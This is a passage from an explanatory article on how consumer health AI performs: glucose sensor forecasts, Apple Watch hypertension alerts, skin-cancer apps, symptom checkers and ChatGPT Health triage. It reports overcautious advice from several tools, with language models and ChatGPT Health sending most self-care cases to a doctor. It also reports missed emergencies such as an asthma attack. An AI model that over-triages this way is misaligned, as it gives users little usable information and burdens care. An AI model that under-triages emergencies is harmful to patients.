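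The FDA announced in an early alert on December 2 that Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of November 14. Keane reported in The Independent that 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. By January 7, 2026, the count had risen to 860 serious injuries, still with seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In February the agency put the recall in its most serious class. These reports don't prove that the fault caused each injury, and they may leave out people who never connected their illness with a wrong reading.

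A falsely low glucose reading can do more harm than prompting a snack and a few needless calories. The FDA warned that users might also skip or delay insulin, which can be life-threatening for someone with type 1 diabetes. If a person's blood glucose is 250 mg/dL and the sensor shows 65, eating sugar would raise a level that is already too high. The Clarke grid puts that error in its worst zone, E.

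The FDA advised people to stop using the affected sensors and to check with a blood glucose meter whenever a reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. That advice works for someone who is awake and feels that something is wrong, but it is harder to follow with a forecast, because a person warned of a low later in the night has no symptoms yet to compare it with. They can still prick their finger before eating or changing their insulin to check whether the forecast started from an accurate glucose reading.

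## Watch alerts and skin-photo apps: what an alert or a silence means

Unlike glucose forecasts, which are for people who already know they have diabetes, screening products look for disease in people without a diagnosis, many of whom feel well. The Apple Watch can notify its wearer of possible hypertension (high blood pressure), and some phone apps are meant to tell whether a mole in a photo is cancerous. Most people who wear the watch will never get a hypertension alert, so what they conclude from not getting one matters as much as what others do after an alert.

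### A month of pulse readings

The watch's optical sensor detects changes in the volume of blood under the skin but doesn't measure blood pressure. An algorithm checks the resulting pulse signal for patterns that are more common in people with hypertension. According to Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, the algorithm uses 60-second recordings taken about every two hours over 30 days.

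Apple built the algorithm in two stages, according to the FDA's clearance summary (FDA, 2025). First, a deep-learning model learned the general features of pulse signals from more than 86,000 people, without using blood pressure readings. A simpler model then learned to tell people with hypertension from people without it, using data from about 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home. The software gives each recording a risk score, and the iPhone combines the scores and notifies the wearer if they suggest hypertension. The notification says that the wearer may have hypertension, but not how likely it is.

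The FDA cleared the feature in September 2025 through the 510(k) route. Apple compared it with an earlier product, Viz HCM, which is prescription software that helps hospital clinicians find a heart muscle disease in electrocardiograms. The FDA judged that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. But a clinician who gets no flag from Viz HCM can still examine the patient, while a watch wearer who gets no alert may have no other reason to think about blood pressure.

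### Six in ten cases without an alert

In Apple's main study, 2,229 adults without a diagnosis of hypertension wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure with a home monitor. Hypertension was defined as an average of at least 130 mmHg systolic (the upper number) or 80 diastolic (the lower one). Among the 1,863 people who provided at least 15 days of usable data, the watch alerted 41.2% of those with hypertension (the sensitivity; 95% interval 37.2% to 45.3%) and gave no alert to 92.3% of those without it (the specificity; 90.6% to 93.7%). Sensitivity was 53.7% for stage 2 hypertension, the more severe kind, so nearly half of the people with the most to gain from an alert did not get one.

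Japan's medical device regulator, PMDA, published the counts for a slightly larger group of 1,942 participants.

| | Hypertension | No hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 243 | 100 |
| No alert | 331 | 1,185 |
| Too little data | 15 | 68 |

About 71% of the alerts were right. Of the 1,516 people who had enough data and got no alert, 331 (22%) had hypertension, compared with 30% of all participants, so people who got no alert were only modestly less likely to have it. The study's preset goals were a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%, so the feature could have met them while missing seven in ten cases. Apple evidently cared more about avoiding false alerts, which is defensible for a product that monitors a very large number of healthy people, although users had no part in that choice.

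A false alert can also come in a later month. The FDA summary describes a two-year study with six separate 30-day periods, in which specificity was 86.4% among 187 people without hypertension, so about 14% of them got a false alert at some point. If false alerts came at random, with a 7.7% chance in each period, about 38% would have gotten one. The errors therefore seem to depend on the person, with some people's pulse signals resembling hypertension month after month. Missed cases may persist in the same way, and wearing the watch longer would then help less than if misses were random. The summary doesn't give long-term sensitivity.

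### Younger and older users

As with any screening test, the positive predictive value depends on the base rate. Suppose 15% of a younger group and 45% of an older group have hypertension without knowing it. Applying the overall sensitivity and specificity from Apple's study to 1,000 users in each group gives these results.

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 62 | 185 |
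| False alerts | 65 | 42 |
| People with hypertension who get no alert | 88 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension after an alert | 49% | 81% |
| Chance of hypertension without an alert | 10% | 34% |

A younger user who gets an alert has about an even chance of having hypertension. An older user who gets no alert still has a 34% chance, more than twice that of a younger person who has never worn the watch. The absence of an alert should therefore reassure older users least, although they are most likely to need treatment.

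Researchers from the University of Utah and the University of Pennsylvania made this kind of calculation for the American population in a JAMA study published in February 2026. They applied Apple's error rates to a national health survey, according to Houston Methodist's *Smartwatch Hypertension Notifications*. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives the underlying likelihood ratios. An alert multiplies a person's odds of having hypertension by 5.35, and silence multiplies them by 0.64.

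The difference between age groups is probably more complicated, because the watch's accuracy also varies with age. The FDA summary reports that, after adjustment for blood pressure and other characteristics, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times. If the watch found 50% of cases in the older group, for example, it would find only about 35% in the younger one. Younger users would also get fewer false alerts, because specificity is higher for them.

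### The warning about silence

The FDA's indications for use include the sentence "The absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension." Apple also acknowledged before the launch that the feature would not detect all cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). Both statements are true but omit how many cases the watch misses. "About 6 in 10 people with hypertension get no alert" would be just as short and much more useful.

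According to AAFP, the alert comes with advice to measure blood pressure at home for seven days and to consult a doctor. This is good advice, because a week of cuff readings is a simple way to find out whether the alert was right. Even a 49% chance of hypertension is easily enough to justify taking the readings.

Silence is harder to explain because there is no moment when a user receives it. It can mean that her blood pressure is normal, that the watch has missed her hypertension or that it has collected too few recordings to judge. About 4% of the people in the Japanese table had too little data, even though they had agreed to wear the watch for a study. The feature passed usability testing, according to the FDA summary, but the summary doesn't include how many people understood what silence means. A company selling a genetic risk test would normally have to show that 90% of answers about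 the test's limitations were correct.

### Ten apps and 193 patients

Skin-photo apps give a more explicit answer, because the user asks about a particular spot. In December 2026, a team led by the dermatologist Murad Alam of Northwestern University published a test of ten of these apps in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. *None of 10 Apps for Checking Moles Recognised Skin Cancer Accurately Enough* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian doctor's summary of the study, says the team had found 16 apps in the Apple and Google stores, with names like "AI dermatologist", but six had disappeared by the spring of 2026.

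The researchers gave each app clinical photographs from 193 patients at Northwestern and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre. Biopsies had shown that 110 of the lesions were benign and 83 were cancerous or precancerous, including 20 melanomas, the most dangerous kind of skin cancer in the set. To meet the study's benchmarks, an app had to flag at least 90% of the dangerous lesions and clear at least 80% of the benign ones.

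No app met the benchmarks for both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0 to about 80%, according to *Apps with Artificial Intelligence Were Poor at Recognising Skin Cancer*, a report on the Russian science site N+1 (Gomenyuk, 2026). The most sensitive app found 80 of the 83 dangerous lesions, and the least sensitive found 35. Two apps reached the sensitivity benchmark, but only by flagging almost every photo. An app with a specificity of 0 flags every benign lesion, so its user would learn nothing from the result.

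For melanoma alone, sensitivity ranged from 0 to 100%. Two apps found all 20 melanomas, but their specificity was no higher than 15%. Another missed all 20, which the dermatologist Angela Lamb called "incredibly scary" in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). These percentages are imprecise because there were so few melanomas. An app that found all 20 could still miss about one in six in the long run, but even on a generous estimate, the app that found none would miss more than 80%.

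The apps might do better or worse at home. The photographs were of good clinical quality, which users' own snapshots may not be. But a doctor had evidently found even the benign lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, and ordinary moles might be easier to classify as benign. Earlier research had similar limitations. Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* describes a review of nine studies of six apps, in which clinicians had chosen the moles and experts had taken the pictures.

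Dangerous spots would make up a smaller share of what people photograph at home than they did in the study, where 43% of the lesions were dangerous. Suppose the share at home were 2%. For every 1,000 spots, an app that just met both benchmarks would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 196 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. The benchmarks are therefore a modest minimum for a consumer product.

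### The Federal Trade Commission's mole cases

In February 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought cases over two skin-photo apps, MelApp, which cost $1.99, and Mole Detective, which cost up to $4.99. According to the FTC, both apps asked users to photograph a mole and enter some information about it, then rated the melanoma risk as low, medium or high. Mole Detective's advertising claimed that the app could "save lives through the early detection of potentially fatal melanoma", as quoted in MobiHealthNews' *FTC fines two melanoma risk detection apps, MelApp and Mole Detective*.

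The FTC charged that the apps' marketers had claimed accuracy without adequate evidence, so it didn't have to prove that the apps gave wrong answers. The settlements barred the marketers from claiming that a device could detect melanoma unless they had reliable scientific evidence from tests of that device on people. The tests had to involve the product itself, so a general study of image recognition would not have been enough. The order set no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

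The sums were small. MelApp's owner, Health Discovery Corporation, had to pay $17,963, about the price of 9,000 downloads, and Mole Detective's original developer paid $3,930. The last defendant, Avrom Lasarow, settled in August 2015 for $58,623, but the FTC suspended the judgment because he could not pay.

Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against the cases. She saw little reason to think that consumers believed the advertisements promised a dermatologist's accuracy, according to Happi's *FTC Cracks Down on Melanoma Detection Apps* (2015). She had a point, since an app could be less accurate than a dermatologist and still be useful. But buyers would need to know how much less accurate it was, and the FTC alleged that the marketers lacked the evidence to tell them.

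### A published 41% and an unpublished 42%

Apple's hypertension alert has a sensitivity of 41.2%, slightly lower than the 42.2% of the least sensitive skin app. But anyone can look up Apple's figure. A doctor can use it to explain to a patient that getting no alert is little reassurance, and independent researchers have used it to estimate the alert's effect on a whole population. The buyer of a skin app usually has nothing comparable. A European review found that only 20% of dermatology apps linked to evidence indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical research, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps in Mobile AI Dermatology* (2026).

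Apple's published figures may become outdated, because the FDA approved a plan that lets the company change the feature without a new application. Apple can retrain the model, change the rule for sending a notification and reduce the minimum amount of data required. It must first show that the new version is not inferior to the original, and it must update the instructions to describe how the new version performs.

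### When a weak alert does more good than harm

Supporters of the alert argue that it reaches people whom doctors miss. Diagnostics World's *Apple Watch Receives FDA Clearance for Hypertension Notifications* (2025) notes that hypertension often has no symptoms and frequently goes undiagnosed. For someone with hypertension who never has her blood pressure checked, a 41% chance of an alert is a clear improvement. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* reported that about 1 million people were expected to get a notification in the first year. If 70% of those alerts were right, 700,000 people would learn they had a treatable condition, and about a million other wearers with hypertension would get no alert.

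The alert does harm if some of those million skip a check they would otherwise have had. Adam Bress, a researcher who has warned about this risk, discusses it in ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. Whether the harm could outweigh the benefit depends on how many people would have had a check anyway. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users have undiagnosed hypertension, so the watch alerts 124 of them and misses 176. All the percentages in the table below are invented.

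| Users | Checked within a year without the watch | Checked after an alert | Extra diagnoses from alerts | Diagnoses lost if silence deters 10% | Diagnoses lost if silence deters 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely see a doctor | 20% | 60% | 50 | 4 | 18 |
| Often see a doctor | 70% | 80% | 12 | 12 | 62 |

The watch does more good than harm for people who rarely see a doctor, even if silence deters everyone who would have had a check, because only 35 diagnoses would be missed. But for people who see a doctor often, the benefit disappears once silence deters one in ten. The supporters' argument is therefore strong for the people they describe, but an expensive watch may well sell best to people who already have regular check-ups. Those users should keep having their blood pressure measured whether or not the watch alerts them.

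The argument is weaker for skin apps. Someone who photographs a mole is often already worried and might otherwise have gone to a doctor. An all-clear from the app removes that worry, and Alam considers a confident all-clear for a melanoma the biggest risk. Delay matters because, as Khusainov points out, a small operation can almost always cure early melanoma.

A Dutch trial of nearly 20,000 members of a health insurance plan offered some of them a free skin app. Over one year, they were no more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer than members without access, but they made more visits for benign lesions, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. One year may be too short to show a benefit, and having access to an app doesn't mean using it. An earlier Dutch study looked more favourable, as users of the app SkinVision had more insurance claims for precancerous lesions than matched non-users,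 according to Dermatology Times. But these users had all checked a suspicious spot with the app, so they already had more reason than the non-users to see a doctor. The trial avoided this problem by comparing everyone who was offered the app with everyone who was not. The same design would work for the watch, with new diagnoses of hypertension as the outcome.

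## Symptom checkers: from a list of causes to advice on where to go

The watch alert and the skin apps each look for one kind of disease. A symptom checker starts from a complaint, such as chest pain or a sore calf, that could have hundreds of causes. It asks questions, lists the most likely causes, and then advises the user how urgently she needs care and where to get it. Doctors call this last step triage. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advising more.

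### One question about a sore calf

Babylon Health, a London company that collapsed in 2023, outlined how its checker worked in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The checker used a model that linked diseases, symptoms and risk factors. Each disease had a base rate, taken from epidemiological data where they existed, and medical experts estimated how often each disease caused each symptom. The base rates could differ between countries. Babylon's chief scientist explained in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) that vomiting, fever and diarrhoea are less likely to mean malaria in London than in Rwanda.

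With each answer, the checker updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who report a sore calf have a blood clot, and the checker asks whether the calf is swollen. If 70% of those with a clot and 10% of the others would say yes, then 14 people with a clot and 98 without one give that answer:

P(clot | swollen) = (0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 12.5%

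If the answer is "no", the probability falls from 2% to 0.7%. The question is useful because the two answers lead to very different probabilities. Asking whether the calf hurts would be useless, since everyone in the group would say yes. Babylon's software looked for the questions that would most help confirm or rule out a disease, and ranked the possible causes by their updated probabilities.

### Why the likeliest cause can't settle the urgency

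Suppose the user says her calf is swollen. A muscle strain might now top the list at 60%, with a clot at 12.5%. If the checker based its advice on the top cause, it would recommend rest. Babylon therefore used a separate rule for triage. For each of six actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, the software multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm that would follow if a person with that disease took that action. It added these results and a penalty for over-triage, then recommended the action with the lowest total.

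In a simplified version with two actions, waiting at home with a clot does 100 units of harm, and an unnecessary urgent appointment does 4.

| Is the calf swollen? | Chance of a clot | Expected harm of waiting | Expected harm of an appointment | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | Urgent appointment |
| No | 0.7% | 0.7 | 4.0 | Wait |

The same decision threshold applies here, so the appointment is worthwhile when the chance of a clot exceeds 4/(4 + 100), or 3.8%. A perfectly calibrated list can therefore lead to bad advice if the maker misjudges the harms. As a safeguard, Babylon added fixed rules for "red-flag" symptoms, which require urgent care whatever the cause. The British health service's checker, NHS 111 online, also has such rules. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested it on ten invented cases. The checker flagged three as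 emergencies on its opening page and asked 8 to 22 questions about each of the others.

In 2019 a British doctor showed how a checker's use of base rates could go wrong. He gave Babylon's checker the case of a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. Undark reports that it suggested depression or a panic attack for a woman, but for a man it also raised possible serious heart problems and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance. *The heart attack gender gap*, from the University of Edinburgh, reports that the makers of an app that gave similar advice defended it as based on probability. But a lower probability justifies different advice only if it falls below the threshold for sending someone to hospital. If the chance of a heart attack were 10% for the man and 4% for the woman, both should go.

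### Telling almost everyone to see a doctor

Under-triage, or advising less care than a user needs, can injure the user and expose the maker to lawsuits and bad publicity. An unnecessary appointment costs the maker almost nothing, so makers set low thresholds for recommending care. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) reports that checkers have advised a medical consultation in as many as 85% of episodes, and that 4 of the 23 checkers in an early study always recommended professional help.

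They calculate how this affects specificity. If 20% of 1,000 episodes need a professional and the checker catches 90% of those, the episodes divide as follows.

| | Needs a professional | Doesn't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Advised to see one | 180 | 670 |
| Advised to manage alone | 20 | 130 |

With a specificity of 16%, the checker is so cautious that its advice gives users very little information. When it advises someone to see a professional, her chance of needing one rises only from 20% to 21%. When it advises her not to, the chance is still 13%.

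### From 11.5% to 90%

Researchers usually test checkers on vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies of 48 checkers. Depending on the study, checkers put the correct cause first in an average of 19% to 38% of cases, and their average triage accuracy was 49% to 90%. Putting the correct cause first in only 38% of cases isn't necessarily a fault, because a calibrated checker would do so if it gave its first suggestions an average probability of 38%. But these studies counted correct answers without comparing them with the stated probabilities.

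A later review also covered language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) and people without medical training. *Accuracy of Online Symptom-Assessment Applications, Large Language Models, and Laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2024; published in a journal in March 2025) screened 1,549 studies and included 19. Individual checkers chose the right level of urgency in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, and language models did so in 57.8% to 76.0%. Laypeople's average accuracy was between 47.3% and 62.4%. Their scores matter because a checker that is right half the time can't be expected to help someone who would be right more often without it.

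The averages by urgency are more informative than the overall ranges. The last two rows of this table combine these averages for two mixes of cases. One has equal numbers of each kind, and the other is an invented mix of 2% emergencies, 28% cases for a doctor's appointment and 70% for self-care.

| Correct advice | Checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
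| Non-emergencies that need a doctor | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care cases | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |
| All cases, equal numbers | 62% | 57% | 58% |
| All cases, mostly self-care | 50% | 35% | 46% |

Language models and laypeople scored about the same when there were equal numbers of cases at each level of urgency. The models did much worse than laypeople when most complaints were minor, because they sent nearly everyone to a doctor. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The laypeople's results will stay relevant longer, and they suggest that people need more help recognising what they can treat at home than recognising an emergency.

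### Why one app can score 11.5% and 77.8%

Both of those scores belong to the same checker, Symptomate, in different studies. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a correct answer. The review by Wallace and colleagues gives an average triage accuracy of 90.1% for the apps in a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues, but the review by Kopka and colleagues gives 25.9% for the same study. The lower figure apparently counts only exact matches on a six-level urgency scale, while the higher one seems to count all safe advice, including advice that was too cautious.

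Researchers also disagree about who decides the correct urgency. Some use a panel of doctors, and others use a single triage nurse. Riboli-Sasco (2023), in *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, criticises a study of emergency department records that classed nearly every case as an emergency because the patients had gone there. People often go to an emergency department with minor problems, so a checker that correctly advised less urgent care could be marked wrong. That study had the lowest average in the review by Wallace and colleagues, 48.8%.

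The vignettes are often unrealistic. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, point out that many come from textbooks and describe clear-cut cases, including some that hardly anyone would look up, such as recurring mouth ulcers. A short vignette also can't answer every question a checker might ask. Clinicians who enter the case tend to fill the gaps from experience, while laypeople guess or ignore the question, so the same checker can give them different advice. Kopka and Feufel recommend having at least two people enter each case, letting them answer "not sure", and using the most common result. Who enters the cases may matter less for a good checker. In *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, the German app Ada recognised 13 of 14 emergencies for each of two people who entered the cases.

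Even a well-designed vignette study can't show how often a checker fails the people who use it at home. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues propose following people through their illnesses and having a panel of doctors decide afterwards what care each person had needed. The study would need at least 310 life-threatening cases to measure accuracy for those cases to within about five percentage points. If such cases make up 0.5% of episodes, that means 310/0.005, or 62,000 episodes. The two earlier studies that recruited from the general population each checked the diagnosis or need for care of fewer than 200 people.

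### Does the advice change what people decide?

Even an accurate symptom checker doesn't help if people ignore its advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined interviews with 24 people and a randomized trial with 600. In the trial, each participant read one of 27 descriptions that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT and chose again.

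| Correct decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor's appointment | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada improved people's decisions, mostly by leading some of them to decide they could manage a minor problem at home. Its own advice was correct in 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and its users were nearly as accurate. ChatGPT made people more cautious, but their decisions were no better or worse overall. Both groups recognised more emergencies afterwards, but only about 22 people in each seem to have read an emergency case, too few to rule out chance. Most people who started with the right answer kept it after seeing wrong advice (21 of 29 in the Ada group and 22 of 36 in the ChatGPT group).

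This is better evidence than a vignette test of the software alone, but the participants weren't ill and the researchers had entered the symptoms for them. A worried person might have described the problem badly or given up halfway through the questions. The trial took place in March 2024, with an older version of ChatGPT. Later studies, including one from Oxford, had people hold the conversation themselves.

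*Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* describes how Ada lists possible causes with a probability for each. Ada presents these probabilities as counts of people, such as "x out of 10". Participants in the interviews found the counts helpful and missed them in ChatGPT's answers. But one participant, who saw that the fifth cause on the list, a broken ankle, applied to 4 in 100 people, decided to go with the most likely cause. This participant read the number correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, since a 4% chance of a fracture could well justify an X-ray. Replacing the counts with words such as "unlikely" would probably make this worse, given how patients misread the side-effect labels. A proper comprehension test would check whether users understand that a cause near the bottom of the list could still be a reason to see a doctor.

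### Babylon's exam results

On June 27, 2018, Babylon announced at the Royal College of Physicians in London that its software could diagnose common diseases as well as human doctors. Part of the evidence came from practice questions for the exam that British general practitioners must pass. Razzaki and colleagues report that the software's top three suggestions included the correct disease for 13 of 15 questions from one part of the exam (87%) and 27 of 36 from another (75%). They compared these scores with the exam's average pass mark of 72%.

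That comparison was weak. With so few questions, the 95% intervals are about 60% to 98% and 58% to 88%, so the checker's true score on either part could have been below the pass mark. The full exam also covers many skills that Babylon didn't test, and the paper itself acknowledges that the results don't show that the checker could pass the whole exam.

Babylon also compared its checker with seven doctors on 100 vignettes. The checker listed the right disease 80.0% of the time, against an average of 83.9% for the doctors. Its triage advice was safe in 97.0% of cases, against 93.1% for the doctors. In *Paper Review* (2018), the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera objected that Babylon had left out exam cases its software didn't cover, while the doctors couldn't skip cases they found hard. General practitioners, some of them Babylon employees, had played the patients, and the paper contained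 no statistical tests. Coiera also noticed that one doctor had done much worse than the rest and seen more cases. Without that doctor, the doctors beat the checker on every measure of diagnosis, though on one by only 0.3 percentage points. The checker still led on safe triage, by 97.0% to 93.7%.

In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in a leading medical journal, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) concluded that Babylon's study gave no convincing evidence that its checker could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. Babylon stood by its results but called the study preliminary, according to Undark. By then the company had publicly made its claim, and patients were already using the checker.

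### "All valid"

David Watkins, a cancer specialist, spent years recording cases in which Babylon's checker appeared to miss serious conditions, including heart attacks. The company called him a "troll" but accepted that 20 of his examples showed genuine errors. *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) reports that Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, wrote to him that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". The MHRA added that several of the issues fell outside its powers. Babylon replied that the regulator had made no public statement about the product's safety and had imposed no penalties.

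In response to a freedom of information request, the regulator, the MHRA, found fewer than five reports from health professionals about symptom-checking apps used by patients. This is weak evidence that the apps are safe. A doctor who treats a heart attack late may never learn that an app had advised the patient to stay at home, and nobody outside the company knows how many people received the same advice.

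Babylon's business failed before anyone settled how safe its checker was. In 2022 its contract with a hospital trust in Wolverhampton, a city of 300,000 people, ended eight years early, with only 5,000 people registered, according to LSE. In August 2023 two Babylon subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in the United States, as Healthcare Dive (2023) reported. The British holding company and the artificial intelligence division went into administration, and an American company, eMed, bought the clinical business (Davies, 2023, *Online healthcare company Babylon places two units into administration*). The collapse doesn't prove the critics right, because a company can fail for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its software. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues wanted to examine Babylon's own evaluation of its service for NHS 111, which seems to have used a panel of doctors to judge real cases, but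 it had disappeared along with the company's website.

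## ChatGPT Health and the trials of assistants as a first stop for care

People have to seek out a symptom checker, but many already have an assistant such as ChatGPT open for other reasons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in its announcement *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week now ask it about health. Symptom checkers take users through a series of questions, but users largely decide what to tell an assistant, so its advice depends heavily on what they type.

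### A health product "not intended for diagnosis"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users could connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, so that the answers would take their test results into account. OpenAI first opened it to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". According to the announcement, more than 260 physicians helped shape how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. Judging that urgency is triage, which is hard to do without some view of what might be wrong.

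On July 23, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Health to all adult users in the United States, including those on the free plan. It also let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. Among people with early access, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. Even for these users, a test of that space alone would have missed most of the health advice ChatGPT gave.

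Two national surveys in 2026 asked American adults how they use AI for health. One came from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, and the other from the Pew Research Center (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

| | KFF, February–March | Pew, June |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 1,343 | 3,488 |
| Use AI for health | 32% (past year) | 34% (ever) |
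| Look up or diagnose symptoms | 27% | 25% |
| Decide whether to see a doctor | 16% | 15% |

The last row amounts to roughly 40 million American adults. In the KFF survey, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. The survey can't show how many of the others needed to see one. About one in five users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and some of them might otherwise have had no advice at all.

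Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of users consider the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% somewhat helpful. But in an earlier Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate. Satisfaction is weak evidence of good triage, because most minor complaints get better whatever the advice. Someone who waited with a dangerous condition and was lucky would also remember the advice as helpful.

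### 960 answers to 30 cases

Two days after ChatGPT Health launched in January, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage. The team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 30 cases from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs.

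The team then presented each of the 60 vignettes in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it harder to get care. This produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation. According to the study log, the underlying model was gpt-5-mini thinking.

Three physicians from the team independently used clinical guidelines to set the correct urgency for each vignette, and they agreed closely. Half the vignettes had one correct answer, and the other half were borderline cases with two acceptable answers. These results are for the vignettes with one correct answer.

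| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged the mildest cases in 65% of responses and under-triaged emergencies in 52%. Some reports have repeated 35% and 48% as the error rates, but those are the shares of correct answers. When the right advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room, the only more urgent option, in 35 of 160 responses. Healthcare Brew's (2026) report that it sent no patient without an emergency to the emergency room can therefore be true only of the milder cases.

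Most of the over-triage came from vignettes without test results or vital signs. In those, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor for 95% of the patients who could have stayed at home, compared with 34% when it had those findings. People at home rarely have such findings, although some who connect their medical records will. One of the four mild cases was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and many people would want a doctor to look at that even if a guideline allows them to wait.

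### Mostly one asthma attack

The 52% comes from only two emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses. It under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin, in 5 of 32. The team later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent all 128 patients to the emergency room.

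Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. If the team had originally chosen stroke instead of asthma, its headline rate would have been 5 of 64, or 8%. The result is less precise than the number of responses suggests, because the 16 versions of each vignette are nearly the same case. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers. The test therefore can't show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

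The study does show a serious and repeatable failure with one common disease, asthma. The patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient could blow out air at only 62% of their usual best rate, and carbon dioxide was building up in their blood. Together with low oxygen, these are signs of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health wrote in one explanation that "this is unstable and needs prompt treatment", but it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Several of its explanations treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

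The ketoacidosis patient was 23 and had type 1 diabetes. One explanation included the correct diagnosis, describing the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis". Even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency, yet the advice was again to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In another response, the advice was to seek emergency care sooner if the patient developed persistent vomiting.

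ChatGPT Health identified both conditions but gave the wrong deadline for seeking care. Babylon had used a separate calculation of harm to judge urgency. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the model made errors in cases with an "element of time", where it misjudged how long a patient could wait. A user who read the word "unstable" might go to hospital anyway, but one who read only the recommendation would probably stay at home. The test didn't include users, so it can't show which response is more common.

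### When a friend says it's nothing

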